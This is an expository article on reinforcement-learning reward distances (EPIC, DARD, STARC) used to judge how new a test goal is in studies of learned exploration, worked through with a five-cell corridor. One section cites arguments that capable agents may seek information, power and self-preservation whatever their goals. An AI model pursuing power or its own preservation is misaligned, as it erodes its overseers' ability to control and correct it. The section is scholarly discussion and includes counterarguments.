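# Measuring How Unrelated Test Rewards Are from Training Rewards in Studies of Learned Exploration

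## What does it mean to say that exploration transfers to a new goal?

Learned exploration is information-gathering behavior that an artificial agent acquires in training, rather than a search routine that a programmer writes for it. Researchers train the agent on many tasks, each with something hidden in it, and the agent learns to look around before pursuing the goal. They then test it on goals that did not occur in training. If it still looks around and succeeds, they report that its exploration transfers, or generalizes, to new goals. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the new goals differ from the training goals, and different ways of measuring that difference can give different results for the same pair of goals.

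Research on learned exploration is part of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the agent is in a *state*, such as its position in a maze, takes an *action*, and arrives in a next state. A *reward function* defines the goal by assigning a number to each step. For example, if the exit of a maze gives a reward of 1 and every other square gives 0, the goal is to get out. The *environment* consists of the states, the actions, the starting state and the *dynamics*, which are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. An environment and a reward function together make a *task*. An *episode* is one run through a task for a fixed number of steps, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in it. Later rewards often count for less, in which case the return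 is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest expected return on a single task.

In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), an outer training process repeatedly draws a task from a *task distribution*, which gives the probability of each task, and adjusts the agent so that it adapts quickly to whichever task it gets. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes this as learning the learning algorithm. A *trial* is all the time the agent spends in one task, and may contain several episodes. The agent is not told which task it has, so it must work that out from the states it reaches and the rewards it receives.

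The kind of exploration an agent learns depends on the number of episodes in a trial and on the *shot*, which is the number of opening episodes whose return does not count. With a shot of zero, the reward from every step counts, so the agent gives up reward when it explores. With a shot of one, the agent can use the first episode to find out what the task is without lowering the return that counts, and as Beck and colleagues point out, it can then take more risks.

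A common design, RL² ("fast RL via slow RL"), uses a neural network whose memory persists from one episode of a trial to the next, so what the agent finds in the first episode can guide it in the second. Training pushes the network toward the best policy for the training distribution, and Beck and colleagues warn that it may generalize poorly to tasks outside that distribution. They contrast it with MAML, which adapts by running an ordinary learning step on the new task's data. MAML adapts more slowly because it must collect full episodes before it updates, but under some conditions it can learn tasks that were not part of training.

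### A corridor with five cells

In a simple example, an agent moves along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It starts each episode in cell 3 and at every step moves one cell left or right, or stays. One cell holds the reward. Each step that ends there gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The agent can detect the reward only by reaching that cell. The reward stays in the same cell throughout a trial but may move between trials. Training places it in cell 1, 2, 4 or 5 with equal probability. Each episode lasts six steps, each trial has two episodes, and there is no discounting.

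An agent that ignores what it finds does badly here. Each step ends in the reward cell with probability at most one quarter, so the agent averages at most 1.5 reward per episode and 3 per trial. A better policy uses the first episode to search cells 2, 1, 4 and 5 in that order, stopping when it reaches the reward. In the second episode it walks straight to that cell.

| Reward in cell | Sweep arrives on step | Return, first episode | Return, second episode |
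|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

That makes 9 points per trial, and no policy scores higher on this distribution. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train language models to act over several attempts at a task. They describe the same pattern as the best strategy for most navigation tasks with hidden targets. The agent finds the target in the first episode, then goes directly to it in the second.

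The sweep is easy to learn in this corridor because no other behavior earns more in the first episode. Suppose each step ending in cell 3 pays 0.7. Staying there earns a certain 4.2 per episode, while the sweep averages only 3.85 in the first, so an agent that maximizes reward over one episode should stay. Over two episodes, sweeping first earns more, 9.35 against 8.4, because the second episode then returns 5.5.

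The same environment and rewards can therefore produce an agent that explores or one that stays put, depending on how much the training objective weighs the second episode. Jiang and colleagues multiply the return of each later episode by a further discount factor, 0.6 by default, and argue that a small factor favors quick exploitation and a large one favors early exploration. In the corridor with the rewarded middle cell, the sweep beats staying put once that factor exceeds about 0.27. Their own trials also stop at the first success, so a second attempt only follows a failure.

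### Finding a reward and pursuing it

An agent's score on held-out tasks, which are reserved for testing, reflects both how well it gathers information in an unfamiliar task and how well it recognizes a reward when it finds one and acts to get more.

If the first episode of the corridor is free and only the second counts, two faulty agents can get the same score for different reasons. One visits all four cells in the free episode, then walks to cell 2 in the second regardless of what it saw. The other stays in cell 3 for the whole free episode and then guesses cell 2, even though it would have gone straight to the rewarded cell if it had found it. Both average 1.5 out of a possible 5.5, although the first fails to use what it found and the second fails to explore.

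High scores can also be misleading. If a test puts the reward in cell 2 every time, an agent that always takes one step left and then stays put gets the maximum score without exploring.

Recognition can fail in a subtler way when the new reward differs in kind. Suppose the hidden cell in the test gives a reward of −1 per step instead of +1. Every nonzero reward in training was positive, so the rules "stop where the reward is positive" and "stop where the reward is not zero" produced identical behavior, and training could not favor one over the other. An agent with the second rule finds the bad cell in every trial and stays there, averaging −9, even though its search transferred completely.

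A robotics experiment shows that the two abilities can be separate outside toy corridors too. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called MetaBFM that an operator can switch between modes at test time. The agent can seek out unfamiliar states, follow rewards as standard meta-RL training taught it to, or estimate the reward function from the rewards it has received so far and act to maximize that estimate. The team tested it on MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles objects on a table, after adding a reward, not used in training, for reaching a hidden target position.

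The exploring mode kept moving the gripper into new parts of the workspace, yet its success rate at the hidden targets stayed near chance. The reward-following mode did no better. Only the mode with an explicit estimate of the reward kept improving, and it did so well past the two-episode trials used in training. The exploring mode ignores the task's reward by design, so its low score doesn't indicate a failure to learn, but it does show that wide coverage alone yields almost no reward. Testing whether *exploration* transferred therefore requires recording where the agent went as well as what it scored, and ideally also checking what it does when given the information directly.

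### What "unrelated" describes

A study that calls its test goals new or unrelated to its training goals may be comparing reward functions, whole tasks, or task distributions. Training and test can be similar in one of these respects and very different in another.

A new reward function changes only how rewards are assigned, while the environment stays fixed. In the same corridor, for example, one function might reward the agent in cell 1 and another in cell 5. Distances such as EPIC, which ranges from 0 for equivalent goals to 1 for opposite ones, compare such pairs.

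A task includes its dynamics as well as its reward, and the dynamics can matter more. If the reward stays in cell 5 but the controls are swapped, so that the action "right" moves the agent left, the reward function is unchanged but the old actions, right and right again, now lead to cell 1. If the reward also moves to cell 1, the reward function is different but the old actions reach the reward. Grigsby and colleagues define a task by a pair of parameters, one for the dynamics and one for the reward, and vary the two separately. Beck and colleagues observe that in practice the tasks in a distribution usually share their states and actions and differ in reward, dynamics or starting state.

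Meta-RL trains on a distribution of goals. Suppose training places the reward only in cells 1, 2 and 5 of the corridor, and the test places it in cell 4. The best search for the three training cells goes left first, then passes through cell 4 on its way to cell 5, so the agent will come across the new reward. Whether it stops there depends on whether it recognizes the reward.

If cell 5 is held out instead and the agent trains on cells 1, 2 and 4, two search orders are equally good during training. One checks cell 4 first, finds it empty and turns back, away from the reward. The other reaches cell 4 after finding cells 2 and 1 empty. In training, the reward was always in cell 4 at that point, so the agent never learned what to do if that cell was empty too. Although both experiments hold out one cell of the same corridor, the first requires almost nothing of the agent's exploration, while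 this one requires a search that training gave it no reason to learn.

Beck and colleagues illustrate meta-RL with a case at the mild end of this range. An agent trains to find goals on a circle around its starting point, and at test time it adapts to a goal whose position it does not know. The position may be new, but the goal still lies on the circle, so an agent that walks the circle will find it. They reserve the term "out-of-distribution" for harder tests, whose tasks the training distribution could not have produced, and they note that researchers often study such cases.

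### Why the claim matters

Interest in whether exploration transfers comes partly from an argument about what capable agents will do whatever their goals are. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines an action as *convergently instrumental* when it helps with a range of objectives. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists information among the proposed examples, next to self-preservation and resources. An agent that gets information for free can always act as it would have without it, so on average it loses nothing, and it gains whenever the information improves its choice. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that training tends to instill the goals that correlate most consistently with reward, such as acquiring resources, which many real-world tasks require. If the same is true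 of seeking information, an agent trained on enough different goals might develop a general tendency to seek it that persists when its goal changes. Only test goals that do not resemble the training goals can provide evidence for this, because otherwise the agent may just have learned where familiar kinds of reward tend to be.

The argument has weak points. Exploration isn't free, so the reasoning about free information does not cover it. In the corridor with the rewarded middle cell, an agent with a single episode did better to stay at home than to sweep. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks which choices tend to be rational for an agent with random desires. He finds specific biases, such as one toward choices that leave less to chance, rather than support for every item on the usual list. Tarsney thinks the thesis about power contains some truth but may predict little, since without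 knowing an agent's final goals one often cannot rank its options by how much power they give. Ngo and colleagues expect that a wider range of training tasks would remove many, but not all, accidental correlations between reward and features of the environment. A correlation between reward and information-seeking would remain only if seeking information increased reward in nearly every task.

"General tendency" is also ambiguous. An agent may explore because exploring helps with its current goal, or because training made exploring a habit that persists whether or not it helps. Both kinds of agent look the same on ordinary held-out goals. To tell them apart, an experimenter can show the agent where the reward is before its first step. An agent that explores to reach its goal will walk straight to the reward, while one that explores out of habit will still search the corridor.

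## How does EPIC measure the gap between two reward functions?

When the environment stays the same, one way to compare two goals is to average the size of the difference between their reward functions, but this average also depends on the scale of the rewards. In the corridor, suppose the next cell is equally likely to be any of the five. A reward of 1 for reaching cell 5 and a reward of 1 for reaching cell 1 differ on two cells, so the average difference is 0.4. A reward of 1 for reaching cell 5 and a reward of 100 for reaching the same cell differ by 19.8 on average, about fifty times as much, although an agent that maximizes one also maximizes the other.

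Bonuses cause a similar problem. Suppose we add a bonus to the reward for cell 5, equal to the new cell's number minus the old cell's number. A step right is then worth 1 more and a step left 1 less. If the old and new cells are drawn independently, the average size of this change is 1.6, four times the gap between the rewards for cells 5 and 1. The best behavior is still to walk to cell 5 and stay there, because the bonuses for a step right and a step left cancel out.

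EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) is a distance that ignores both kinds of change. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) introduced it to compare a reward function learned from human demonstrations or preferences with the true one, without first training an agent on the learned reward. It was not designed to measure how new a test goal is, and some of its guarantees are less useful for that purpose. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan et al., 2025) credits EPIC as the pioneering distance of its kind, on which the later distances DARD and STARC build.

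### Reward functions that encode the same goal

The bonus in the corridor is an example of *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. In the corridor, Φ was the cell number and γ was 1. Gleave and colleagues describe shaping in their conference slides as "moving reward in time", because the agent receives some reward earlier and has it subtracted later. Over an episode of T steps, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the episode never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started, so it changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

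Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this is the only addition that is safe in general. Any other can make a worse policy look optimal unless one assumes something more about the environment. Multiplying every reward by a positive number is also harmless. Gleave and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when some positive λ and some potential Φ satisfy

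R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every state, action and next state. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the dynamics and wherever the agent starts. A constant added to every reward falls under this rule too when γ is below 1, since a constant potential of c/(γ − 1) adds exactly c to each step. Within one particular environment more changes are harmless than these, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set. EPIC ignores only the changes that are harmless everywhere.

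The cancellation leaves a term for the final state, and in a finite episode that term does not vanish. Gleave and colleagues assume that every episode ends in the same state, which is not true of the corridor. For example, if the reward is in cell 1 and we add shaping with a potential of twice the cell number, an agent that walks to cell 1 and stays there for the rest of its six steps earns 5 − 4 = 1, while an agent that touches cell 1 once and then walks to cell 5 earns 1 + 4 = 5. The shaping has changed the best policy, yet EPIC puts the two reward functions at distance zero. Studies of learned exploration often use short episodes of fixed length, so in those studies a distance of zero means that the two reward functions set the same goal over a long horizon, but not necessarily that they lead to the same behavior in the experiment.

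### Canonicalization

EPIC first rewrites each reward function in a standard form, so that all shaped versions of one reward become identical. This step needs a distribution over states and a distribution over actions. Let S and S′ be two states drawn independently from the first, and A an action drawn from the second. The canonical form of R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

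where E denotes the average over the random draws. The formula takes the reward for the step, adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state, subtracts the average reward for leaving the old state, and subtracts a constant. Afterwards the average reward for leaving any state is zero.

Applying the formula to the corridor bonus alone, s′ − s with γ = 1, shows why shaping disappears. The average cell number is 3.

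- The step itself contributes s′ − s.
- The average bonus for leaving the new cell is 3 − s′, which cancels the s′.
- The average bonus for leaving the old cell is 3 − s, and subtracting it cancels the −s and the remaining 3.
- The constant is the average bonus over all steps, which is 0.

The bonus cancels completely. The formula is linear in R, so the bonus also cancels when it is added to a real reward, and the same algebra works for any potential and any discount factor.

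The cancellation is exact when S and S′ come from the same distribution. Otherwise, a term remains, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) writes as γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)]. This term is the same for every step, so the next stage of EPIC, which removes constants, eliminates it.

### Pearson distance and the coverage distribution

The canonical rewards can still differ in scale. EPIC deals with this by measuring how strongly they correlate. The Pearson correlation ρ is 1 when one quantity rises in exact proportion to the other, −1 when it falls in exact proportion, and 0 when there is no linear relation between them. Multiplying either quantity by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves ρ unchanged. EPIC converts the correlation into the Pearson distance,

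D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for ρ = 1, 1 for ρ = −1, and about 0.71 for ρ = 0.

The square root gives the EPIC distance a geometric meaning. Suppose we treat each canonical reward function as an arrow whose coordinates are its rewards on different steps, and rescale both arrows to length 1. *STARC* (Skalse et al., 2023) restates EPIC as half the straight-line distance between the tips. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so an EPIC distance of 0.71 corresponds to a right angle. This also makes EPIC a pseudometric, meaning the distance is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, but can be zero for two functions that are not identical.

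EPIC computes its correlation over steps (s, a, s′), weighted by a *coverage distribution* that the researcher chooses. This distribution might weight all conceivable steps equally, include only steps that the dynamics allow, or include the steps that some agent took. Different choices can give different distances for the same pair of rewards.

### The corridor distances

If state, action and next state in the corridor are drawn independently and uniformly, the coverage includes impossible jumps such as cell 1 to cell 5. A reward of 1 for arriving in the goal cell depends only on the next state, so every averaged term in the canonicalization formula is a constant. The canonical reward is 0.8 for steps that end in the goal cell and −0.2 for all others. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) also applies EPIC to rewards that don't depend on the action, and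 leaves out the final constant because it doesn't affect the correlation.

When two reward functions have different goal cells, the product of their canonical rewards is 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16 at two of the five next cells and 0.04 at the other three, so the average product is −0.04. Each canonical reward has a variance of 0.16, so the correlation is −0.04/0.16 = −0.25 and the EPIC distance is √(1.25/2) ≈ 0.79.

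The distance does not depend on where the two goals are, so it is 0.79 both for neighboring cells and for the two ends of the corridor. It depends only on the number of cells. With n cells the correlation is −1/(n − 1), so a corridor of 100 cells gives 0.71 for every pair. Restricting the coverage to possible steps leaves the distance at 0.79 if a step into a wall keeps the agent where it is and every pair of cell and action gets equal weight, because each cell is still the next cell one time in five.

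Another way to encode the same goals is to make the reward for each step the negative of the distance between the new cell and the goal, so that arriving at the goal gives 0 and arriving two cells away gives −2. An agent that knows the goal still walks there and stays.

| Goal cells | Reward of 1 at the goal | Reward of minus the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
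| 1 and 3 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The pairs missing from the table are mirror images of those in it. Cells 4 and 5, for example, are as far apart as cells 1 and 2. With the second encoding, EPIC mostly tracks how far apart the goals are. Cells 1 and 5 are exact opposites because the distances to them always add up to 4, so any gain on one goal is an equal loss on the other.

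A researcher who trains on cells 1, 2 and 5 and holds out cell 4 could therefore report that the nearest training goal is either 0.79 or 0.29 away, depending on how the code assigns the reward, even though the physical arrangement is the same.

Two encodings of the same goal can also be farther apart than two different goals. When the goal is cell 5, a reward of 1 at the goal and a reward of minus the distance to it are 0.38 apart, while the distance rewards for cells 4 and 5 are 0.29 apart. The two encodings are not at distance zero because they are not equivalent in every environment. If a wall closed off cell 5, an agent with the distance reward would go to cell 4, while an agent rewarded only at cell 5 would have no preference among the remaining cells. A third encoding, which gives 1 at the goal plus a bonus for each cell of progress toward it, would be at distance zero from the reward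 of 1 at the goal, because a bonus for progress, unlike a reward for being close, is potential shaping.

The EPIC distance of 0.38 reflects a real difference between the two rewards, but that difference appears only in corridors other than the experiment's. EPIC therefore measures something broader than whether a test goal requires new behavior in this environment.

### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance guarantees similar results. Suppose an agent learns the best policy for reward B and someone then scores it on reward A. Its *regret* is the return it loses compared with the best policy for A. In an environment with finitely many states and actions,

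regret ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖₂ is the typical size of reward A, the square root of its average square. K expresses the coverage assumption. At every moment in an episode, the probability that either optimal policy takes a given step must be at most K times the weight of that step in the coverage distribution. If an optimal policy takes a step that the coverage distribution leaves out, no finite K exists and the theorem gives no guarantee.

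The proof starts from the geometric form of EPIC, which implies that, after rescaling, the average absolute difference between the two canonical rewards is at most 2D. Neither optimal policy takes any step more than K times as often as that step appears in the coverage distribution, so each policy's returns under the two rewards differ by at most K/(1 − γ) times that average. Replacing one optimal policy with the other therefore lowers the return by at most twice this amount, or 4KD/(1 − γ). Converting back to the original units of reward A multiplies the bound by at most 4‖R_A‖₂.

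The corridor shows how loose the bound is. There are 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 combinations of state, action and next state, each with weight 1/75. An optimal policy that starts in cell 3 takes its first step with certainty, so K must be 75. The size of the reward is √(1/5) ≈ 0.45. The bound is then about 537 × D/(1 − γ), but the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so the theorem constrains the regret only when D is below about 0.002. Restricting the coverage to the 15 possible steps lowers K to 15 and raises that threshold to about 0.009. For every pair of different goals in the table, D is far above both thresholds.

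EPIC bounds regret only from above, which matters more when choosing unrelated test goals than when checking a learned reward, its original purpose. As the distance approaches zero, the bound tightens and the regret must shrink. But a large distance, which is what someone choosing an unrelated test goal wants, does not imply a large regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no reward distance could guarantee a large regret in every environment, because if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same and the regret is zero for any pair of rewards. STARC's distances provide both upper and lower bounds, but they take the environment's dynamics into account.

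### Tests on known rewards

Gleave and colleagues first tested EPIC on rewards whose relationships they already knew. In a 3×3 grid, they defined two rewards, Sparse and Dense, that look quite different. Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, and the EPIC distance between them is 0.

Two other rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy in the grid as long as every move succeeds, but the distance between them is 0.27. The difference becomes visible when the floor is slippery and a move can go wrong. Under Cliff, a slip from the middle row can lose 4 points, so the best policy takes the top row and accepts a penalty of 1. In the ordinary grid, two trained agents would appear to have the same goal. EPIC compares rewards across all environments, which is an advantage here because the agent may later face a slippery one.

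*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* also compares EPIC with two simpler distances. Episode return correlation compares the total returns of whole episodes instead of the rewards of single steps. The nearest-point distance searches for the equivalent version of one reward that lies closest to the other. In PointMass, where an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin, these methods gave distances of 0.56 and 0.58 for a pair of equivalent rewards, which should be zero. EPIC gave a distance below 0.001. A quick version of EPIC, which estimated the averages from a few thousand sampled steps, took 17 seconds for 25 comparisons, while training policies for the rewards would have taken over four hours.

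EPIC missed a similarity between rewards for Hopper, a simulated robot, that the correlation of episode returns captured. The researchers rewarded Hopper for either running or backflipping, in one direction or the other. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 for every pair of running and backflipping rewards, but the correlation of episode returns was higher when both rewards favored the same direction. An EPIC distance of 0.71 therefore need not mean that two goals are unrelated.

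### Predicting the return of trained agents

The most informative experiment used PointMaze, in which a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. The team used the known true reward to generate training data for four learned rewards. One came from regression on reward labels and one from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. One of these depended only on states and the other on states and actions.

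Gleave and colleagues computed the EPIC distance of each reward from the true one under three coverage distributions: steps from an agent moving at random, from an expert, and from a mixture that kept switching between the two. They then trained new agents on each reward, with nine random seeds, and scored them on the true reward in both the original maze and a test maze with the wall moved, where a policy from the original maze runs straight into the wall.

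| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
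| Mirage | 0.017 | under 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Except for Mirage, small distances go with good returns and large distances with bad ones, in both mazes and under all three coverage distributions. The prediction for the test maze is the stronger result because the distances were computed using only the original maze.

The match is coarse, though, because the distances only separate two good rewards from two bad ones, with none in between. Of the good ones, the regression reward was closer to the true reward, but agents trained on the preference reward did better in the test maze. They also did better than agents trained on the true reward, so some of the variation in returns comes from policy training rather than from the rewards. Of the bad ones, one had about twice the distance of the other under the mixture (0.89 versus 0.40), but agents trained on it got only slightly worse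 returns.

The adversarial method trains a policy alongside the reward. For both adversarial rewards, this policy did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable on the steps that the accompanying policy took and poor elsewhere, where an untrained agent spends its time.

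### Mirage and the choice of coverage

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward function to make their own method fail. It equals the true reward almost everywhere, but near one spot, the "mirage", it gives a higher reward than the true goal does. The spot is far from the start, on the other side of the wall, so an agent moving at random rarely reaches it, and the expert has even less reason to go there.

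Under random steps, Mirage was closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards, at a distance of 0.017. Under expert steps, it was indistinguishable from the true reward. Yet agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst adversarial reward, because they eventually found the spot. Only the mixture of expert and random steps revealed the problem, with a distance of 0.397, because the expert steps took the agent around the wall and the random steps made it stray from the path.

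The random-step estimate's wide 95% interval was a warning sign. It ran from 0.003 to 0.035, about as wide as an interval around 0.017 can be, whereas the intervals for the four learned rewards were within 1% of their averages. This kind of instability occurs when a few rare steps change the distance a lot. But the interval under expert steps stayed below 0.0001, so a narrow interval doesn't prove good coverage.

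In the corridor, the distance also depends on which cells the coverage distribution includes. Suppose one reward function gives 1 in cell 5, and another gives 1 in cell 5 and 10 in cell 1. If the coverage distribution leaves out cell 1, the two functions agree on every step it contains, so their distance is 0. If it includes all five cells equally, the distance is 0.76.

Gleave and colleagues suggest in their slides, as a rule of thumb, that narrow coverage makes rewards look too similar and broad coverage makes them look too different. Their further tests support the claim about broad coverage. When they drew states, actions and next states independently from the range that random movement visits, the regression reward's distance from the true reward rose from 0.036 to 0.128. When they drew all of them from fixed distributions unconnected to the maze, the distance rose to 0.398. Most of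 those steps were physically impossible jumps, on which the learned reward had no training data.

The first half has exceptions, such as a test called Jail, in which the agent moved at random inside a tiny square that did not include the goal. The regression reward's distance from the true reward was 0.705. The better of the two adversarial rewards, at 0.558, was the one that had looked worst before. These distances are probably large because the true reward hardly varies inside such a small area, so small errors in the learned reward dominate the correlation. The distance for Mirage, which exactly equals the true reward there, stayed at practically zero.

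Canonicalization evaluates rewards on some impossible steps even when the coverage distribution has none, because it always draws the next state independently of the current one. Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that this evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. The objection is weaker for the goals in exploration studies, since a programmer usually writes those rewards and they have a definite value on any step.

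Narrow coverage is the greater danger for such studies. A coverage distribution taken from the trained agent's behavior, which is the natural choice, reflects where the training rewards were. For example, the agent that trained with the reward in cell 1, 2 or 4 never needed to enter cell 5, so a test reward in cell 5 is zero on all its steps. Correlation with a constant is undefined, so the EPIC distance between that test reward and each training reward is undefined too. If the test reward also gave 1 in cell 4, its distance from the training reward for cell 4 would be 0 on those steps, whatever it gave in cell 5.

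## What changes when the distance takes the environment's dynamics into account?

EPIC compares two reward functions on steps the agent can never take as well as on those it can. In the corridor, suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 for a jump from cell 1 straight to cell 5, a second gives −1 for the same jump, and both give 0 for every other step. The agent moves at most one cell at a time, so it never makes the jump, and every policy scores zero under both functions. But canonicalization is linear, so the canonical form of one function is the negative of the other's. Their correlation is −1 and their EPIC distance is 1, the value for opposite goals.

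Excluding impossible steps from the coverage distribution doesn't help, because canonicalization still averages over all five next cells. The average reward for leaving cell 1 is therefore 1/5 under one function and −1/5 under the other, which changes the canonical reward of every ordinary step into or out of cell 1. The correlation over the 15 steps the agent can take is still −1.

A distance can avoid this problem by using the environment's dynamics. DARD uses them in its averages, and the STARC distances use them more thoroughly.

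### DARD

Wulfe and colleagues introduced DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. It keeps EPIC's Pearson distance but changes the canonicalization to

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state that the agent might reach from s by a random action, and S″ is a state that it might reach from s′. DARD needs a model of the dynamics to sample these states, and researchers can learn that model from data.

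Potential shaping still cancels out. If the reward is just the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the average reward for leaving s′ contributes γ²Φ(S″) − γΦ(s′), and subtracting the average reward for leaving s contributes −γΦ(S′) + Φ(s). Adding these to the original term leaves γ²Φ(S″) − γΦ(S′), which the last average removes.

That last average pairs a successor of s with a successor of s′, and the agent may be unable to go from one to the other. In the corridor, a step from cell 2 to cell 3 has cell 1 among the successors of the old cell and cell 4 among the successors of the new one, so DARD uses the reward for a jump from cell 1 to cell 4. If one function assigns that jump a reward of 1 and another assigns it −1, and the random actions that lead to the two successors are independent, DARD subtracts γ/9 from the step 2→3 under the first function and adds it under the second. Their distance is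 1, although every policy earns the same return under both. DARD never uses the reward for the longer jump from cell 1 to cell 5, because successors of adjacent cells are at most three cells apart. *STARC* proves that the same defect occurs in an environment with three states that the agent visits in a fixed loop.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a space to a random goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. They compared each reward's distance from the true one with the return of agents trained on it, as Gleave and colleagues did in PointMaze. One reward, Feasibility, is a shaped version of the true reward on possible steps and random noise on impossible ones. The table gives distances computed on steps from an agent that acts at random.

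| Environment | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls | Feasibility | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher | Feasibility | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
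| Reacher | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC wrongly places Feasibility far from the true reward. In Reacher, it also wrongly ranks the preference reward above the regression reward, although agents trained on the preference reward did much worse. DARD avoids both errors, but the size of its distances is hard to interpret. In Reacher, return falls by more than half as the distance rises from 0.050 to 0.064, while in Bouncing Balls it falls by about a tenth as the distance rises from 0.028 to 0.110. Replacing the true dynamics with learned ones changed the distances little, except on expert steps in Reacher, where small errors in the predicted states made the learned rewards look closer to the true reward than they were.

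DARD works badly when all the steps available from a state earn nearly the same reward. This happens in robot simulations with short time steps and a smooth reward, such as the negative distance to the goal. Subtracting the local average then removes most of the signal and leaves mostly noise in the learned reward.

### S′-redistribution

The two jump rewards are equivalent because they give each action in each state the same expected reward, not because of potentials. An agent chooses its action but not the outcome, so only these expected rewards matter to it. An *S′-redistribution* is any change to a reward function that keeps them all the same. Suppose the corridor is slippery and "right" succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for success and 0 for a slip, so the two rank all policies identically. In a corridor without slips,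 an S′-redistribution can change only the rewards for impossible steps, but it can set those to any value.

Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that within one environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. Shaping and positive scaling don't change EPIC and DARD distances, but S′-redistribution can.

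The corridor has five cells, three actions and five conceivable next cells, so a reward function consists of 75 numbers. The rewards for the 60 impossible steps are irrelevant. Potential shaping accounts for another 5 dimensions, one per cell. The remaining 10 dimensions determine how the function ranks policies, though their overall scale doesn't affect the ranking.

### How a STARC distance works

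STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, a family of distances that share one recipe:

1. Canonicalize. A linear function turns each reward into a standard form that differs from it only by shaping and S′-redistribution. Two rewards must get the same form exactly when those two changes account for the whole difference between them.
2. Normalize. Dividing by the size of the canonical reward removes its scale. Any norm will do, such as the square root of the sum of squares (L2), the sum of absolute values (L1) or the gap in return between the best and the worst policy. A canonical reward of zero stays zero.
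3. Measure. The distance between the two normalized rewards is the result, in any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm.

Among canonicalizations, the easiest to compute is *value-adjusted levelling* (VAL):

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

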